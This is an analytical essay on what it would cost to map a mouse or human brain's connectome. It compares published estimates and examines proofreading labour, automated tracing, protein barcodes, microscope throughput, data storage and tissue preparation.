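The $10 million figure comes from Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London has worked with E11 Bio. In July 2023 he published a blog post arguing that light microscopy could lead to a mouse connectome at that price. The post's title includes the condition "if it eliminates proofreading". The table lists his figure with the later ones.

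| Price | Source | What it pays for | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Rodriques, 2023 | One mouse connectome | Light microscopy eliminates proofreading |
| Tens of millions, perhaps $10 million | Payne, 2024 | Each connectome after the first | Someone has already paid for development and microscopes |
| A hundredth of the current cost | Payne, 2024 | A mouse connectome by December 2029 | Barcodes replace most proofreading, and imaging and segmentation also get cheaper |
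| $100 million | E11 Bio, in Asimov Press | A mouse connectome in five years | E11 Bio completes its tools |
| $100 million | Schons, 2026 | A mouse map in about five years | Expansion, barcodes and automatic proofreading all deliver |
| Low hundreds of millions | Schons, 2026 | The first mouse connectome | Proofreading is "basically automated" |
| Tens of millions | Schons, 2026 | Each one after that | The same, with the microscopes already paid for |

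Ten million dollars is 14 cents per neuron. At $50 an hour, that would pay for ten seconds of a proofreader's time, with nothing left for anything else, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the condition in Rodriques's title. Even without proofreading, $10 million is hard to reach today, because segmentation alone would cost $18–35 million with 2025 methods. Segmentation would have to become several times cheaper again for $10 million to cover a whole connectome.

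Payne cites Rodriques's post for the $10 million and a 2019 post by the scientist Adam Marblestone for the tens of millions. In 2025, Payne and Marblestone suggested $30 million per brain. The two earlier posts were forecasts, written before LICONN, when nobody had traced all the neurons in any piece of tissue with a light microscope. LICONN has since made the imaging part of those forecasts more believable, but it relied on people to correct the results.

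Payne's hundredfold reduction is easier to check, because he breaks it down. He expects imaging to cost a tenth of Wellcome's figure, or $30 million, and segmentation a tenth to a hundredth, or $8–80 million. Together these come to $38–110 million. To bring the total down to a hundredth of Wellcome's, or $81–221 million, the cost of proofreading would have to fall by a factor of more than 100, from $7–21 billion to less than $200 million. Asimov Press, in an otherwise favourable article about E11 Bio, says nobody yet knows how much labour barcodes will save.

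The saving on imaging is also less certain than Payne suggests. He cites the ExA-SPIM paper for his claim that light-sheet microscopes and expansion can match the resolution and throughput of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost, but ExA-SPIM has matched only the throughput. Calculations by Collins and colleagues support his claim better, at least for the microscopes themselves.

Schons gives two prices for mapping a mouse brain in the same essay. He writes that recent breakthroughs offer a path to a full map for $100 million, but later puts a first connectome in the low hundreds of millions. The higher price fits the $200–300 million in his earlier guide. The $100 million could be an average over several brains. Using the middle of the ranges in that guide, $200 million up front and $60 million for each brain, the average falls to $100 million at the fifth brain. The $100 million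 also matches E11 Bio's own target, so he may have taken it from there. The higher price is the better one for planning a single brain.

These figures are also not independent estimates. Rodriques has collaborated with E11 Bio, Payne works there, Marblestone has written with Payne, and Schons thanks Payne and Marblestone and counts E11's barcodes among his three breakthroughs. They may all be right, but their agreement is weak evidence because they have largely drawn on the same ideas and on one another.

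### How much brain anyone has imaged this way

E11 Bio's roadmap includes a target that outsiders can check. In December 2024 Payne wrote that the organisation aimed to increase both the volume it imaged and the number of distinct barcodes about tenfold each year, which would put it on track for a whole mouse brain within five years.

The starting point was a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus, which Payne previewed in the roadmap and planned to publish in early 2025. It came out that October. In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report imaging 10 million cubic micrometres, or 0.01 cubic millimetres. That is ten times the size of the main LICONN slab, but at a coarser resolution. They swelled the tissue only fivefold and traced only the neurons that carried barcodes. Their voxels have 40 times the volume of LICONN's,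 which saves imaging time. But reading the barcodes takes up much of the time saved, because the team had to image 23 proteins over seven rounds of staining.

The largest published volumes show how far resolution and scale still pull apart:

| Experiment | Original volume (cubic mm) | Expansion | What researchers could trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LICONN, cortex | 0.001 | 16-fold | All neurons, with most spines |
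| E11 Bio pilot, hippocampus | 0.01 | 5-fold | Neurons carrying barcodes |
| Lattice light sheet, olfactory bulb | 32 | 2-fold | Axons, but not all dendrites and synapses |
| ExA-SPIM, whole mouse brain | 500 | 3-fold | A sparse set of labelled neurons |

Among expansion microscopy datasets, only LICONN's images are good enough for a connectome, and a mouse brain has about 500,000 times the volume of the slab LICONN imaged. Electron microscopists passed one cubic millimetre years ago with MICrONS, which is about a thousand times the volume of LICONN's slab.

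E11 Bio's target from the end of 2024 was to image 0.1 cubic millimetres by the end of 2025 and a whole cubic millimetre by the end of 2026. It has published nothing close to that. In May 2026 the newest posts on its blog were from October 2025, and in July its home page, *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience*, still featured the same 0.01 cubic millimetres. The number of barcodes hadn't visibly grown either, since the 2025 release used the same 18 protein tags that Payne had shown in 2024.

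E11 Bio may have larger datasets that it hasn't released, and volume could grow quickly once the chemistry is settled, because more microscopes can then work in parallel. But going from 0.01 to 500 cubic millimetres is a 50,000-fold increase, which would take 4.7 years if volume grew tenfold each year. If that growth began in July 2026, E11 Bio would image its first whole mouse brain in the spring of 2031, more than a year after the date in its roadmap.

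## Whether machines can take over the correction of errors

The high and low estimates for a mouse connectome differ mainly in the cost of proofreading, and in 2025 two groups published methods for reducing it. Google's software, PATHFINDER, could cut the cost of proofreading a mouse brain to roughly $75–370 million if its results on one piece of cortex hold elsewhere. E11 Bio's protein barcodes are much further from saving that much, mostly because they don't yet reach enough neurons.

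Payne puts proofreading at more than 95 percent of the cost of a connectome made with electron microscopes, the top of the range from Wellcome's figures. Asimov Press applies the same 95 percent to the fruit fly connectome, which cost over $40 million. But that share is hard to reconcile with the 33 person-years of proofreading that UKRI reports for the fly. Even at $210,000 per person-year, that work would have cost about $7 million, or a sixth of the total. The 95 percent makes more sense as a forecast for mice, and it depends on how long it takes to correct a mouse neuron.

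### Three hours or forty

Wellcome's summary figure of 100,000 person-years works out to just under three hours per mouse neuron. Other estimates are more than ten times as high. *Mapping the Molecular Brain*, a British funding proposal, puts the manual work at 30 hours and £1,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report an expert's estimate of 40 hours, which costs $400 if a company outsources the work at $10 an hour. A reconstruction service would charge a laboratory $500 to $1,000 per neuron. At $1,000 each, 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion.

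Much of the disagreement comes from people having different neurons in mind. The 40-hour figure is for a pyramidal cell in the cortex, which has a long, thin, heavily branched axon and which proofreaders treat as the hardest case. Most of a mouse's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with far simpler shapes. If those took half an hour each, as fly neurons do, an average of three hours would mean that only about 6 percent of the brain's neurons, or roughly four million, could take 40 hours. The mouse cortex has more than ten million neurons, most of them pyramidal, so three hours is probably too low an average.

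The time needed also depends on how much of each neuron people correct. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that Harvard and Google mapped, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron, but the block was only 0.17 millimetres thick and most axons soon left it. The 40 hours for a mouse pyramidal cell likewise cover only the local part of its axon. Following the axon across the brain would take longer. In 2016, a team at the Janelia research campus traced whole axons by hand, using light microscope images in which only a few neurons glowed. Each cell took 40 to 60 hours, according to Medical Xpress' *A new platform for brain-wide imaging and reconstruction of neurons* (2016). The team hoped to reduce this to a few hours.

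The number of corrections supports the higher figures. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a release of about 1,500 proofread cells from MICrONS, the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, took more than a million edits. That is about 670 edits per cell. Each edit, including finding the error, would take three and a half minutes at 40 hours per cell, but 16 seconds at three hours per cell.

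At $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year, the larger labour estimates that Mineault and colleagues took from Wellcome's report come to $6–20 billion, close to the $7–21 billion that Wellcome budgeted for proofreading. The budget is therefore almost certainly based on outsourced labour and an average of about 9 to 29 hours per neuron.

| Average hours per neuron | Person-years for a mouse brain | Cost at $10 an hour | Cost at $50 an hour |
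|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 (Wellcome's summary) | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 8.6 (low figure from Mineault and colleagues) | 300,000 | $6 billion | $30 billion |
| 29 (their high figure) | 1 million | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| 40 (every neuron as hard as a pyramidal cell) | 1.4 million | $28 billion | $140 billion |

The $70 billion estimate for a whole brain is too high, because it assumes that every cell would cost as much to correct as the hardest ones. But nobody has tested the average costs either. By January 2025 people had corrected about 1,700 axons in the MICrONS block, those of roughly 2 percent of its neurons, and they had chosen those cells for their scientific interest rather than at random.

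### How PATHFINDER joins the pieces

Engineers usually tune tracing software to leave doubtful pieces apart, because a wrong merge corrupts the tracing of two neurons at once and is hard to undo. This produces many fragments, and proofreaders spend much of their time deciding which ones belong together.

PATHFINDER starts with an ordinary segmentation and generates many possible ways of assembling the fragments into neurons. A second model, which processes a larger region of tissue at once, then scores each assembly by how plausible its shape is. For example, axons don't usually double back on themselves or sprout from the middle of another axon, and a model trained on enough corrected neurons can learn such patterns. Human proofreaders do something similar when they zoom out to check whether a join makes sense.

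Its developers tested it on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex, which is a fairer test than a hand-picked sample. Its error rate was a tenth that of the best earlier software. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this let proofreaders work up to 84 times as fast.

The speed is more useful for a budget than the ratio. With PATHFINDER, one person could correct about 67,200 cubic micrometres of brain an hour. At that rate, 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, at just over six minutes per neuron. This would cost $74 million at $10 an hour and $372 million at $50. Finishing in five years would take about 750 full-time proofreaders.

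A quicker method is to divide Wellcome's $7–21 billion by 84, which gives $83–250 million. The low end agrees well with the direct calculation at the same wage, but the high end doesn't. An 84-fold gain that ends at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour must have started at 800, a speed at which a mouse brain would take about 310,000 person-years. PATHFINDER's developers therefore compared their software with the low end of the labour range, so dividing the high end by 84 overstates the remaining work. Dividing the 100,000 person-years in Wellcome's summary by 84 understates it, giving a third of the work that PATHFINDER's own speed implies.

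Later work from Google fits the same total. Google Research trained PATHFINDER on artificial neuron shapes made by another model, MoGen. According to thenote.app's summary of the work, *AI-generated synthetic neurons*, this removed a further 4.4 percent of errors and could save over 150 years of manual labour on a mouse brain. If 4.4 percent of the labour is 150 years, all of it is about 3,400 years. The agreement shows that Google still expects thousands of person-years of checking, but it isn't an independent test of the speed.

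### What the mouse budget becomes

Wellcome's $300 million for imaging, $18–35 million for segmentation at 2025 speeds and $74–372 million for proofreading add up to about $390–710 million, excluding storage. That is less than a tenth of the low end of Wellcome's range. Proofreading would make up between a fifth and a half of the bill, and imaging would become at least as important.

Payne's hundredfold saving required the cost of proofreading to fall below $200 million. He expected to achieve that with barcodes, which only light microscopes can read. PATHFINDER would bring proofreading for electron microscopy below $200 million too, if proofreaders earned less than about $27 an hour. The remaining arguments for expansion microscopy would then be its cheaper imaging and its ability to label proteins, which matters more for an emulation than for a wiring map alone.

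The total could be higher, because the 84-fold gain is the best case and relied on unusually good images. These were made with IBEAM-mSEM, which uses a beam of ions to strip away very thin layers of tissue between images, leaving smaller gaps for the software to bridge than in tissue cut with a knife. With ordinary slices, the gain would probably be smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute many of the errors in existing maps to missing sections and other imaging defects, and the MICrONS team had to reconstruct its block in separate parts because sections were lost. Using IBEAM-mSEM might also offset some of the saving, since thinner layers mean more images per brain and therefore more microscope time.

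There is some evidence of progress on ordinary knife-cut slices. In a thin slab of mouse hippocampus imaged from such slices, proofreading a pyramidal cell's axon was five times as efficient as in MICrONS, which would cut the cost from $400 to about $80. This result also comes from a personal communication by the expert who supplied the 40-hour figure. If the gain applied to every neuron, a budget of $7–21 billion would fall to $1.4–4.2 billion. A cautious donor might treat that lower range as the price with knife-cut slices today, and $390–710 million as the price if PATHFINDER's gain carries over.

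### How barcodes would match fragments

Protein barcodes address the same problem by labeling the neurons in the tissue. Software can use the labels to join fragments of a neuron even across a torn or missing section, where there is no shape to follow.

Park and colleagues make the labels from 18 protein tags. Each tag is a short sequence attached to a fluorescent protein that spreads throughout the cell, and a separate harmless virus carries each one. The team injects a mixture of all 18 viruses into the brain. Every neuron picks up a random few and makes only their tags. After the tissue has swollen, antibodies reveal the tags a few at a time, and the pattern of present and absent tags is the barcode. Eighteen tags give 2^18, or 262,144, possible patterns, including the useless one with no tags.

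The pilot volume of 0.01 cubic millimetres contained 298 cell bodies, of which 146 (49 percent) carried at least one tag. These tagged cells averaged about four tags each. About 80 percent of them had a barcode that no other cell in the volume shared, and most of those that did share a barcode had only one tag.

Duplicates would quickly become common in a larger volume, because cells don't use all 262,144 patterns equally. A few tags turn up much more often than others, and most cells have only a handful. From the observed distribution, Park and colleagues calculate that about half of the cells would share a barcode with another once 5,000 cells were labelled. If all the patterns were equally likely, that would happen at about 180,000 cells, which is still far fewer than the 70 million neurons in a mouse.

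They expect to solve this by adding tags, since each new one doubles the number of patterns. Thirty tags would give about a billion patterns, which they think could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. But even if all the barcodes were equally common, about 6 percent of mouse neurons would share one by chance. This may not matter much, because two neurons with the same barcode are usually far apart, so software can use their positions to distinguish them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 tags, only about 10 million of a human brain's 80 billion neurons would form a synapse with a neuron that has the same barcode.

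### What the barcodes have saved so far

E11 Bio's main reported result is an eightfold increase in the distance that software can follow a neuron before making an error, compared with the same tissue imaged in a single colour at only fivefold expansion. That baseline is much easier to beat than good electron microscope images, so the eightfold gain can't be added to PATHFINDER's or compared directly with it.

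Park and colleagues first gave the tracing software the barcodes along with the shapes. The expected run length, which is the average error-free distance from a random point on a neuron, rose from about 5 to 18 percent of the maximum possible. The effect on labour was smaller, since the number of corrections a person would still have to make fell only by about half, from 1,466 to 690. Proofreading costs rise and fall with the number of corrections, and half of Wellcome's budget would still be billions.

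A later step matched the remaining fragments by barcode, and the team measured its accuracy in a smaller region. The score for wrong splits improved by 60 percent, from 0.144 to 0.057, while the score for wrong merges worsened from 0.010 to 0.029. Since there were fewer merges to begin with, the result was clearly better overall, and it kept improving as the team used more tags. In a whole brain, however, the merges could be a serious problem, because each one gives a neuron connections that belong to another. The team could also reconnect some fragments across simulated gaps of hundreds of micrometres, but matching became less reliable as the gap grew and more neurons with similar barcodes came within range.

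Coverage is the harder limit on savings. A barcode does little for neurons that don't carry one, and half of the cells in the pilot had none even though the team injected the virus directly into that area. For a whole brain, viruses would have to be delivered through the blood or by many injections. One of the better viruses for delivery through the blood reaches 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. If barcodes removed all human work on a fifth of the neurons, the proofreading bill would fall by a fifth. To cut the bill a hundredfold, barcodes alone would have to eliminate at least 99 percent of the labour, which means they would have to work on nearly every neuron, especially the difficult ones.

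Park and colleagues present the method as ready for tracing labelled neurons in ordinary laboratory work, and their results support that. A connectome would also need much greater expansion and a stain that shows the unlabelled neurons, as in LICONN, the expansion microscopy experiment that traced every neuron in a tiny slab. Park and colleagues suggest combining barcodes with shape-based software such as PATHFINDER. That seems the most promising use for barcodes, because they can help where shape fails altogether, such as across lost sections, and a project could then accept incomplete labelling.

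### Which errors would remain on long axons

Proofreading a small block of tissue should give a better estimate of the cost for a whole brain than of the accuracy. If software makes errors at a steady rate per cubic millimetre, a volume 500 times as large needs 500 times as many corrections, so the hours of work per cubic millimetre stay the same. But the errors that proofreaders miss accumulate along an axon, so a long axon is far less likely than a short one to be reconstructed intact. A missed break near the cell body also cuts off every branch beyond it, so a few missed errors can remove most of a neuron's distant connections.

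Whole brains also contain tissue that isn't like the test block. In white matter, thousands of similar axons run side by side, rather than in many directions as in the cortex, so the software has fewer clues from shape. The evidence on how well proofreading models work on new tissue is mixed. *ConnectomeBench2* reports a model that matches human accuracy at correcting splits and recognising merges across several species. Its accuracy falls on data that differ from its training set, but measuring how much the data differ can help predict where this will happen. A project could use such predictions to decide which regions people should check first, though people would still have to correct enough white matter, brainstem and cerebellum by hand to train the models on those tissues.

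Software that specialises in tracing long axons still leaves work for people. *PointTree: Automatic and accurate reconstruction of long-range axonal projections of single-neuron* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that follows the long-range axons of individual labelled neurons. In a summary published with the paper, a reviewer judged the program far better than earlier ones but put its accuracy below 90 percent. It works on light microscope images with far less detail than a connectome needs, so its results are little evidence of whether PATHFINDER will succeed, but they do show that long axons remain difficult to trace even when most of the neighbouring fibres are invisible.

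How much correction is enough depends on the purpose. *Autoproof* (2025), a study of automatic correction in the fruit fly, calls it intractable to ensure that a whole segmentation is right. Teams set a target for the share of connections they can assign to a known neuron and stop when they reach it. In the fly, automatic ranking of the likely joins let people make 90 percent of them with about a fifth of the effort. Stopping there would save a mouse project a lot of labour, and many studies of circuits could use the result, but nobody knows whether an emulation could. The missing tenth would consist largely of thin, awkward fibres, so errors would affect some kinds of connection more than others.

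### The falling cost per neuron

Supporters of brain mapping often cite the fall in price per neuron, from $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent larval zebrafish work and a projected $1 by 2030. The past prices are based on three projects, for the worm, the fly and the zebrafish, and on experts' estimates of current costs. The zebrafish teams had not finished proofreading when the report came out, so the $100 figure is partly a forecast too. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a precise trendline for reconstruction can't be drawn, because projects have differed in computing power, image quality and what they set out to trace.

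The figures, taken at face value, show the price halving about every five years between 1986 and 2025. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. That's possible, since PATHFINDER alone offers a gain of the right size in one step, but it doesn't follow from the past trend.

The animals also differ in brain volume per neuron. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a larval zebrafish about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres. That is 800 cubic micrometres per neuron, compared with about 7,100 in a mouse. Going from $100 per fish neuron to $1 per mouse neuron would therefore require the price per unit of tissue to fall nearly 900-fold. The revised mouse budget of $390–710 million comes to $6–10 per neuron. Even if proofreading were free, imaging alone would cost more than $4 per neuron by Wellcome's estimate,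 so reaching $1 would also require much cheaper microscopy.

Earlier forecasts correctly identified tracing as the main obstacle but were too optimistic about ways around it. In "Conneconomics" (2013–14), Adam Marblestone and colleagues estimated that electron microscopes could image a whole mouse brain for less than $100 million, and that tracing axons through the images would largely determine the total cost. Ten years later, Wellcome put the imaging at $300 million, three times the earlier estimate, and correcting tracing errors was by far the largest expense.

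Their cheaper options have fared worse. They thought light microscopes might identify both neurons at each synapse from molecular labels, without tracing any axons, and so map a mouse brain for less than $10 million. Park and colleagues can now read such labels, but they still have to trace the neurons between them. The paper's lowest estimate, $100,000 to $1 million, relied on giving neurons DNA or RNA barcodes and sequencing the pairs that met at synapses. A single sequencing experiment can now show where more than 100,000 neurons send their axons, but sequencing has so far shown which neurons connect to which, the information a connectome requires, for only hundreds.

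## What it would cost to scan a human brain

The microscopes for a whole human brain could cost as little as $1 billion if someone can combine the speed of one existing light microscope with the sharpness of another. A finished map would cost roughly $40–115 billion at 2025 computing prices, even if software corrected every tracing error. Having people correct the errors, at the best speed so far, would add at least $180 billion.

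A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging it takes about 2,400 times as many microscope-years. Some methods developed for mice require a living animal, so they can't be used on a human donor at any budget.

### Electron microscopes

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes would need about four years, or 80 scope-years, to image a mouse brain. Nobody has done this, and the calculation assumes that every microscope runs day and night at 200 million voxels a second, the top of the range they give for real operation. A human brain would take 192,000 scope-years at that speed and twice as many at the bottom of the range.

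Other estimates are similar. Collins and colleagues project 333,000 scope-years for refitted microscopes like Princeton's, and a third estimate assumes 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 scope-years. Estimates based on speeds from finished work are higher. The whole brain would take 1.05 million scope-years at the rate at which a 61-beam machine imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and Collins and colleagues calculate 3.6 million for a cheaper type of microscope described in 2020.

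The cost depends heavily on the choice of microscope. A five-year scan would need about 67,000 of Princeton's microscopes, which would cost $33 billion to buy and about as much again to maintain. The 91-beam instruments are faster, so 38,400 would be enough, but they can cost $10 million each, or $384 billion in all. An estimate of around $100 billion is therefore reasonable for Princeton's microscopes but much too low for the 91-beam instruments.

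Staff and buildings would add to this. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, collected rough hourly costs from scientists who use the instruments. They put a multi-beam electron microscope at $575 an hour and a Princeton-style one at $125. At those rates, scanning a whole human brain would cost about $970 billion with multi-beam machines and $365 billion with Princeton-style ones. Kording and colleagues claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy. A factory with thousands of identical machines should also need fewer staff per machine.

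Photoemission electron microscopy, a newer kind of electron microscopy, might narrow the gap with light microscopes. It uses ultraviolet light to knock electrons out of a slice and forms an image from them. Kording and colleagues list its speed as seven trillion voxels an hour and its cost as $275 an hour. At that rate, imaging a human brain with 10-nanometre voxels would cost about $47 billion.

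### Light microscopes

Imaging a human brain with the microscope from the LICONN experiment would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years. At $500,000 each, the price Kording and colleagues give for a confocal microscope, the microscopes for a five-year scan would cost $89 billion. Expanding the tissue therefore saves little on imaging unless the microscope is also much faster.

The table gives the purchase cost for a five-year scan with each type of machine, before upkeep.

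| Method | Scope-years | Machines | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 192,000 | 38,400 | up to $384 billion |
| Refitted electron microscope (Princeton) | 333,000 | 67,000 | $33 billion |
| LICONN's confocal | 890,000 | 178,000 | $89 billion |
| 2024 light sheet, 24-fold expansion | 373,000 | 75,000 | $7.8 billion |
| Lattice light sheet, tenfold expansion | 125,000 | 25,000 | $7.5 billion |
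| ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's sharpness | 16,000 | 3,200 | $0.6–0.8 billion |

The microscope in the bottom row doesn't exist, because images from ExA-SPIM, the fast light-sheet microscope, are still too coarse to trace every neuron. Collins and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its voxels would be about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres even after 24-fold expansion. Even with the sharper lens now in development, dimmer tissue might make the camera ten times slower. In that case, the scan would take 160,000 scope-years and the microscopes would cost $5.6–8 billion, about the same as the other light-sheet designs.

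A faster scan would also cost more. To finish in one year instead of five, a project would need 16,000 of these hypothetical machines, for $2.8–4 billion, and the machines would still have years of use left when the scan ended. At the $125 an hour that Kording and colleagues give for ExA-SPIM, the full cost of running them would be about $18 billion. Electron microscopy would cost 20 to 55 times as much on the same basis.

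### Why other estimates are so much higher

Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. He multiplies his prices for a mouse connectome by 1,000, using current costs for microscopes and storage and assuming that software has taken over nearly all proofreading. The $1–4 billion above covers only microscopes, while his figures cover a finished map.

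Computing probably accounts for most of the difference. At 2025 speeds, segmenting a human brain would take 2.4 to 4.8 million graphics chips running for a year, which would cost $42–84 billion at $2 per chip-hour. With the methods behind Wellcome's 2023 estimate, it would have cost far more. E11 Bio gives a figure of $800 million for aligning and segmenting a mouse brain, which scales up to $1.9 trillion for a human brain.

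| Item | Human brain, light microscopes |
|---|---|
| Microscopes, with upkeep for the five-year version | $1–4 billion |
| Staff to prepare the tissue | $0.1–0.2 billion |
| Segmentation at 2025 speeds | $42–84 billion |
| Hard disks | $0.2–26 billion |
| Total if no one has to proofread | $43–114 billion |
| Proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed | $179–893 billion |

The total without proofreading is close to what Schons expects, but it doesn't support his large gap between the first brain and the next. He attributes the gap to the up-front cost of microscopes, but the light microscopes for a mouse cost only a few million dollars, so most of his $150–250 million in up-front spending must go on something else. Much of that is presumably development, which a project pays for once, not 1,000 times over for a larger brain. Segmentation costs as much for later brains as for the first. His factor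 of 1,000 is also too small for anything that grows with volume.

Proofreading is a bigger threat to the budget than any of this. Even with PATHFINDER, Google's tracing software, people would need 17.9 billion hours to correct a human brain, or almost nine million person-years. Even if proofreaders earned only $10 an hour, software would have to cut those hours by another factor of 45 to bring the bill down to $4 billion. Before PATHFINDER, experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron on the cubic millimetre of human cortex, and at that rate 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours.

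According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and 16 billion are in the cortex. A project that skipped the cerebellum would have 80 percent fewer neurons to trace but would save only 10 percent on imaging. The result wouldn't be a whole brain, and the remaining neurons would include nearly all the difficult ones.

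### Storing the images

Zanichelli and colleagues expect the raw images of a human brain to fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on brain size, compared with one exabyte (a thousandth of a zettabyte) for a mouse. With one byte per voxel instead of two, the range would be 1 to 1.4 zettabytes. Existing human data support figures of this size, since the cubic millimetre of cortex already imaged produced 1.4 petabytes, which scales up to 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain.

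They cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, so one uncompressed human brain would take up around 15 percent of it. The table uses the 2023 disk price of $11 per terabyte given by Collins and colleagues, and excludes the cost of the machines, power and staff needed to run the disks.

| What the project keeps | Size | Cost of disks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images, 10-nanometre voxels, two bytes | 2.4 zettabytes | $26 billion |
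| Raw images, 18-nanometre voxels, one byte | 206 exabytes | $2.3 billion |
| 10-nanometre images, compressed 128-fold | 19 exabytes | $0.2 billion |
| A list of the synapses in the neocortex, 16 bytes each | 2.6 petabytes | $29,000 |

The 128-fold compression comes from software that researchers tested on electron microscope images, where it didn't make tracing noticeably worse. Nobody has shown that it works as well on expanded tissue with several colours. A project could compress each image as it came off the microscope, so it would never need to store the full 2.4 zettabytes. Backup copies would double or triple the cost of compressed storage but still leave it below $1 billion.

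Discarding the images altogether would save a little more money but be much riskier. The scan destroys the brain, so a team that had thrown away something important couldn't scan it again. Zanichelli and colleagues think early projects should keep enough raw data to show the small structures inside cells, because nobody knows yet which details an emulation needs. They don't say how much compression this would allow.

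Moving the data looks easier. A one-year scan in a single colour would produce about 600 terabits a second, or 5 terabits a second after compression. Detectors at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, already produce about 8,000 terabits a second and filter them down to 400. Scanning in thirty colours would raise the compressed flow to 140 terabits a second, which a facility with its own data centre next door could still handle.

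### Staining the same tissue again and again

An emulation will probably need to know which receptors and other proteins are at each synapse. A microscope can separate only a few colours at once, so to see more proteins, technicians have to wash out one set of antibodies, add another and image the tissue again. E11 Bio's mouse pilot needed seven rounds. Imaging a whole human brain seven times at full resolution would take 112,000 microscope-years instead of 16,000, and the microscopes for a five-year scan would cost $4–6 billion.

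The extra rounds might not need full sharpness. An image half as sharp in each direction has an eighth as many voxels, so six such rounds would take less time than the first. The LICONN team also trained software to predict where certain synaptic proteins were from the shapes in the main image alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to save staining rounds in larger volumes. This works only for proteins whose presence shows in the shape of a synapse, so receptors that behave differently but look the same would still need their own antibodies.

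Kording and colleagues warn that even a good protein map may not be enough, because the number of receptors at a synapse doesn't determine how strongly it acts. They suggest testing this in small samples, by measuring how neurons behave and then imaging the same tissue. It is important to do this before a human scan, because the antibodies have to be chosen before the most expensive work begins.

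### Barcodes need living neurons

Protein barcodes are the main alternative to better tracing software, and they almost certainly can't be used on a whole human brain in their present form. Neurons have to make the barcode proteins themselves, which dead tissue can't do. A donor would have to receive a mixture of 18 or more engineered viruses while alive, for no medical benefit, and then live long enough for the proteins to reach the ends of every fibre.

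Getting barcode genes into brain cells would be difficult even with a willing volunteer, because viruses injected into the blood miss most of the cells and the alternative is to inject the brain itself at many sites. Zanichelli and colleagues treat genetic methods for recording from single neurons as unusable in living people, partly on ethical grounds, even though those methods need fewer genes than barcodes do.

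Researchers might be able to barcode small pieces of human brain, because surgeons sometimes remove tissue to treat epilepsy and laboratories can keep it alive for experiments. These samples could help train tracing software on human neurons, but a whole-brain project would have to follow fibres by their shape and the proteins they already contain. The low price for a human map therefore depends on software like PATHFINDER, even though barcodes may help with mice.

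### Preserving and cutting a human brain

Mouse tissue is in such good condition because researchers pump fixative through the animal's blood vessels as they kill it. With a human donor, they would have to wait for death, then get the fixative through a brain 2,400 times as large before the tissue deteriorated. The cubic millimetre of human cortex avoided this problem because surgeons removed it from a living patient.

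The brain would then have to be cut up, because at 24-fold expansion a human brain kept in one piece would be over 3.5 metres long. Cutting it into one-millimetre cubes would produce 1.2 million blocks, each of which would swell to 1.6 centimetres across at 16-fold expansion. If each block needed 1.5 to 2.5 hours of a technician's time, the work would take 900 to 1,500 person-years. Allowing for some slack, a one-year scan would therefore need 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff, at a cost of perhaps $100–200 million. Space would not be a problem, as the expanded gel would have a total volume of about five cubic metres.

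That estimate assumes the chemistry will work better than it has so far. LICONN has worked only on sections up to 0.3 millimetres thick, so each block might have to be split into three or four pieces, which would add labour and create more cut surfaces. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody has tried expansion at anything like human scale, and that uneven swelling and differences between batches remain unsolved.

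Cuts matter more in a human brain because its fibres are longer. A fibre that runs straight for ten centimetres through one-millimetre blocks crosses about a hundred cuts. If software matched the two ends correctly at 99 percent of cuts, it would trace only 37 percent of such fibres without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, it would trace about 90 percent. No one has measured the real rate across a series of expanded blocks.

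Electron microscopy would need far more cuts. Collins and colleagues estimate that 200 automatic slicing machines could cut a mouse brain in less than two days but would need more than 11 years for a human one. A human brain would make about 3.3 billion slices, each three millimetres square and 40 nanometres thick, and losing one in a thousand would leave 3.3 million gaps.

### Monkeys first, and perhaps X-rays

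A team could test much of this on monkeys before scanning a human brain. Based on Zanichelli and colleagues' storage figures, a marmoset's brain is about 12 times the size of a mouse's, and a macaque's is about 200 times. Scanning a macaque brain with the hypothetical fast microscope would take about 1,400 scope-years, so finishing in five years would require $50–70 million worth of machines. Monkeys would also be a better stand-in for human tissue than mice. In one study, neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those in mice.

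X-rays might eventually replace both kinds of microscope, because they pass through thick tissue and so need fewer cuts. A consortium called SYNAPSE is using about ten synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays, to image a whole human brain. It has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is far too coarse to show synapses. Swelling the tissue 16-fold in each dimension would improve the effective resolution to about 19 nanometres, but would multiply the volume to be scanned by 4,096. Even at the consortium's target of 12 cubic millimetres a minute, one X-ray pipeline would need almost 800 years to image the swollen brain.

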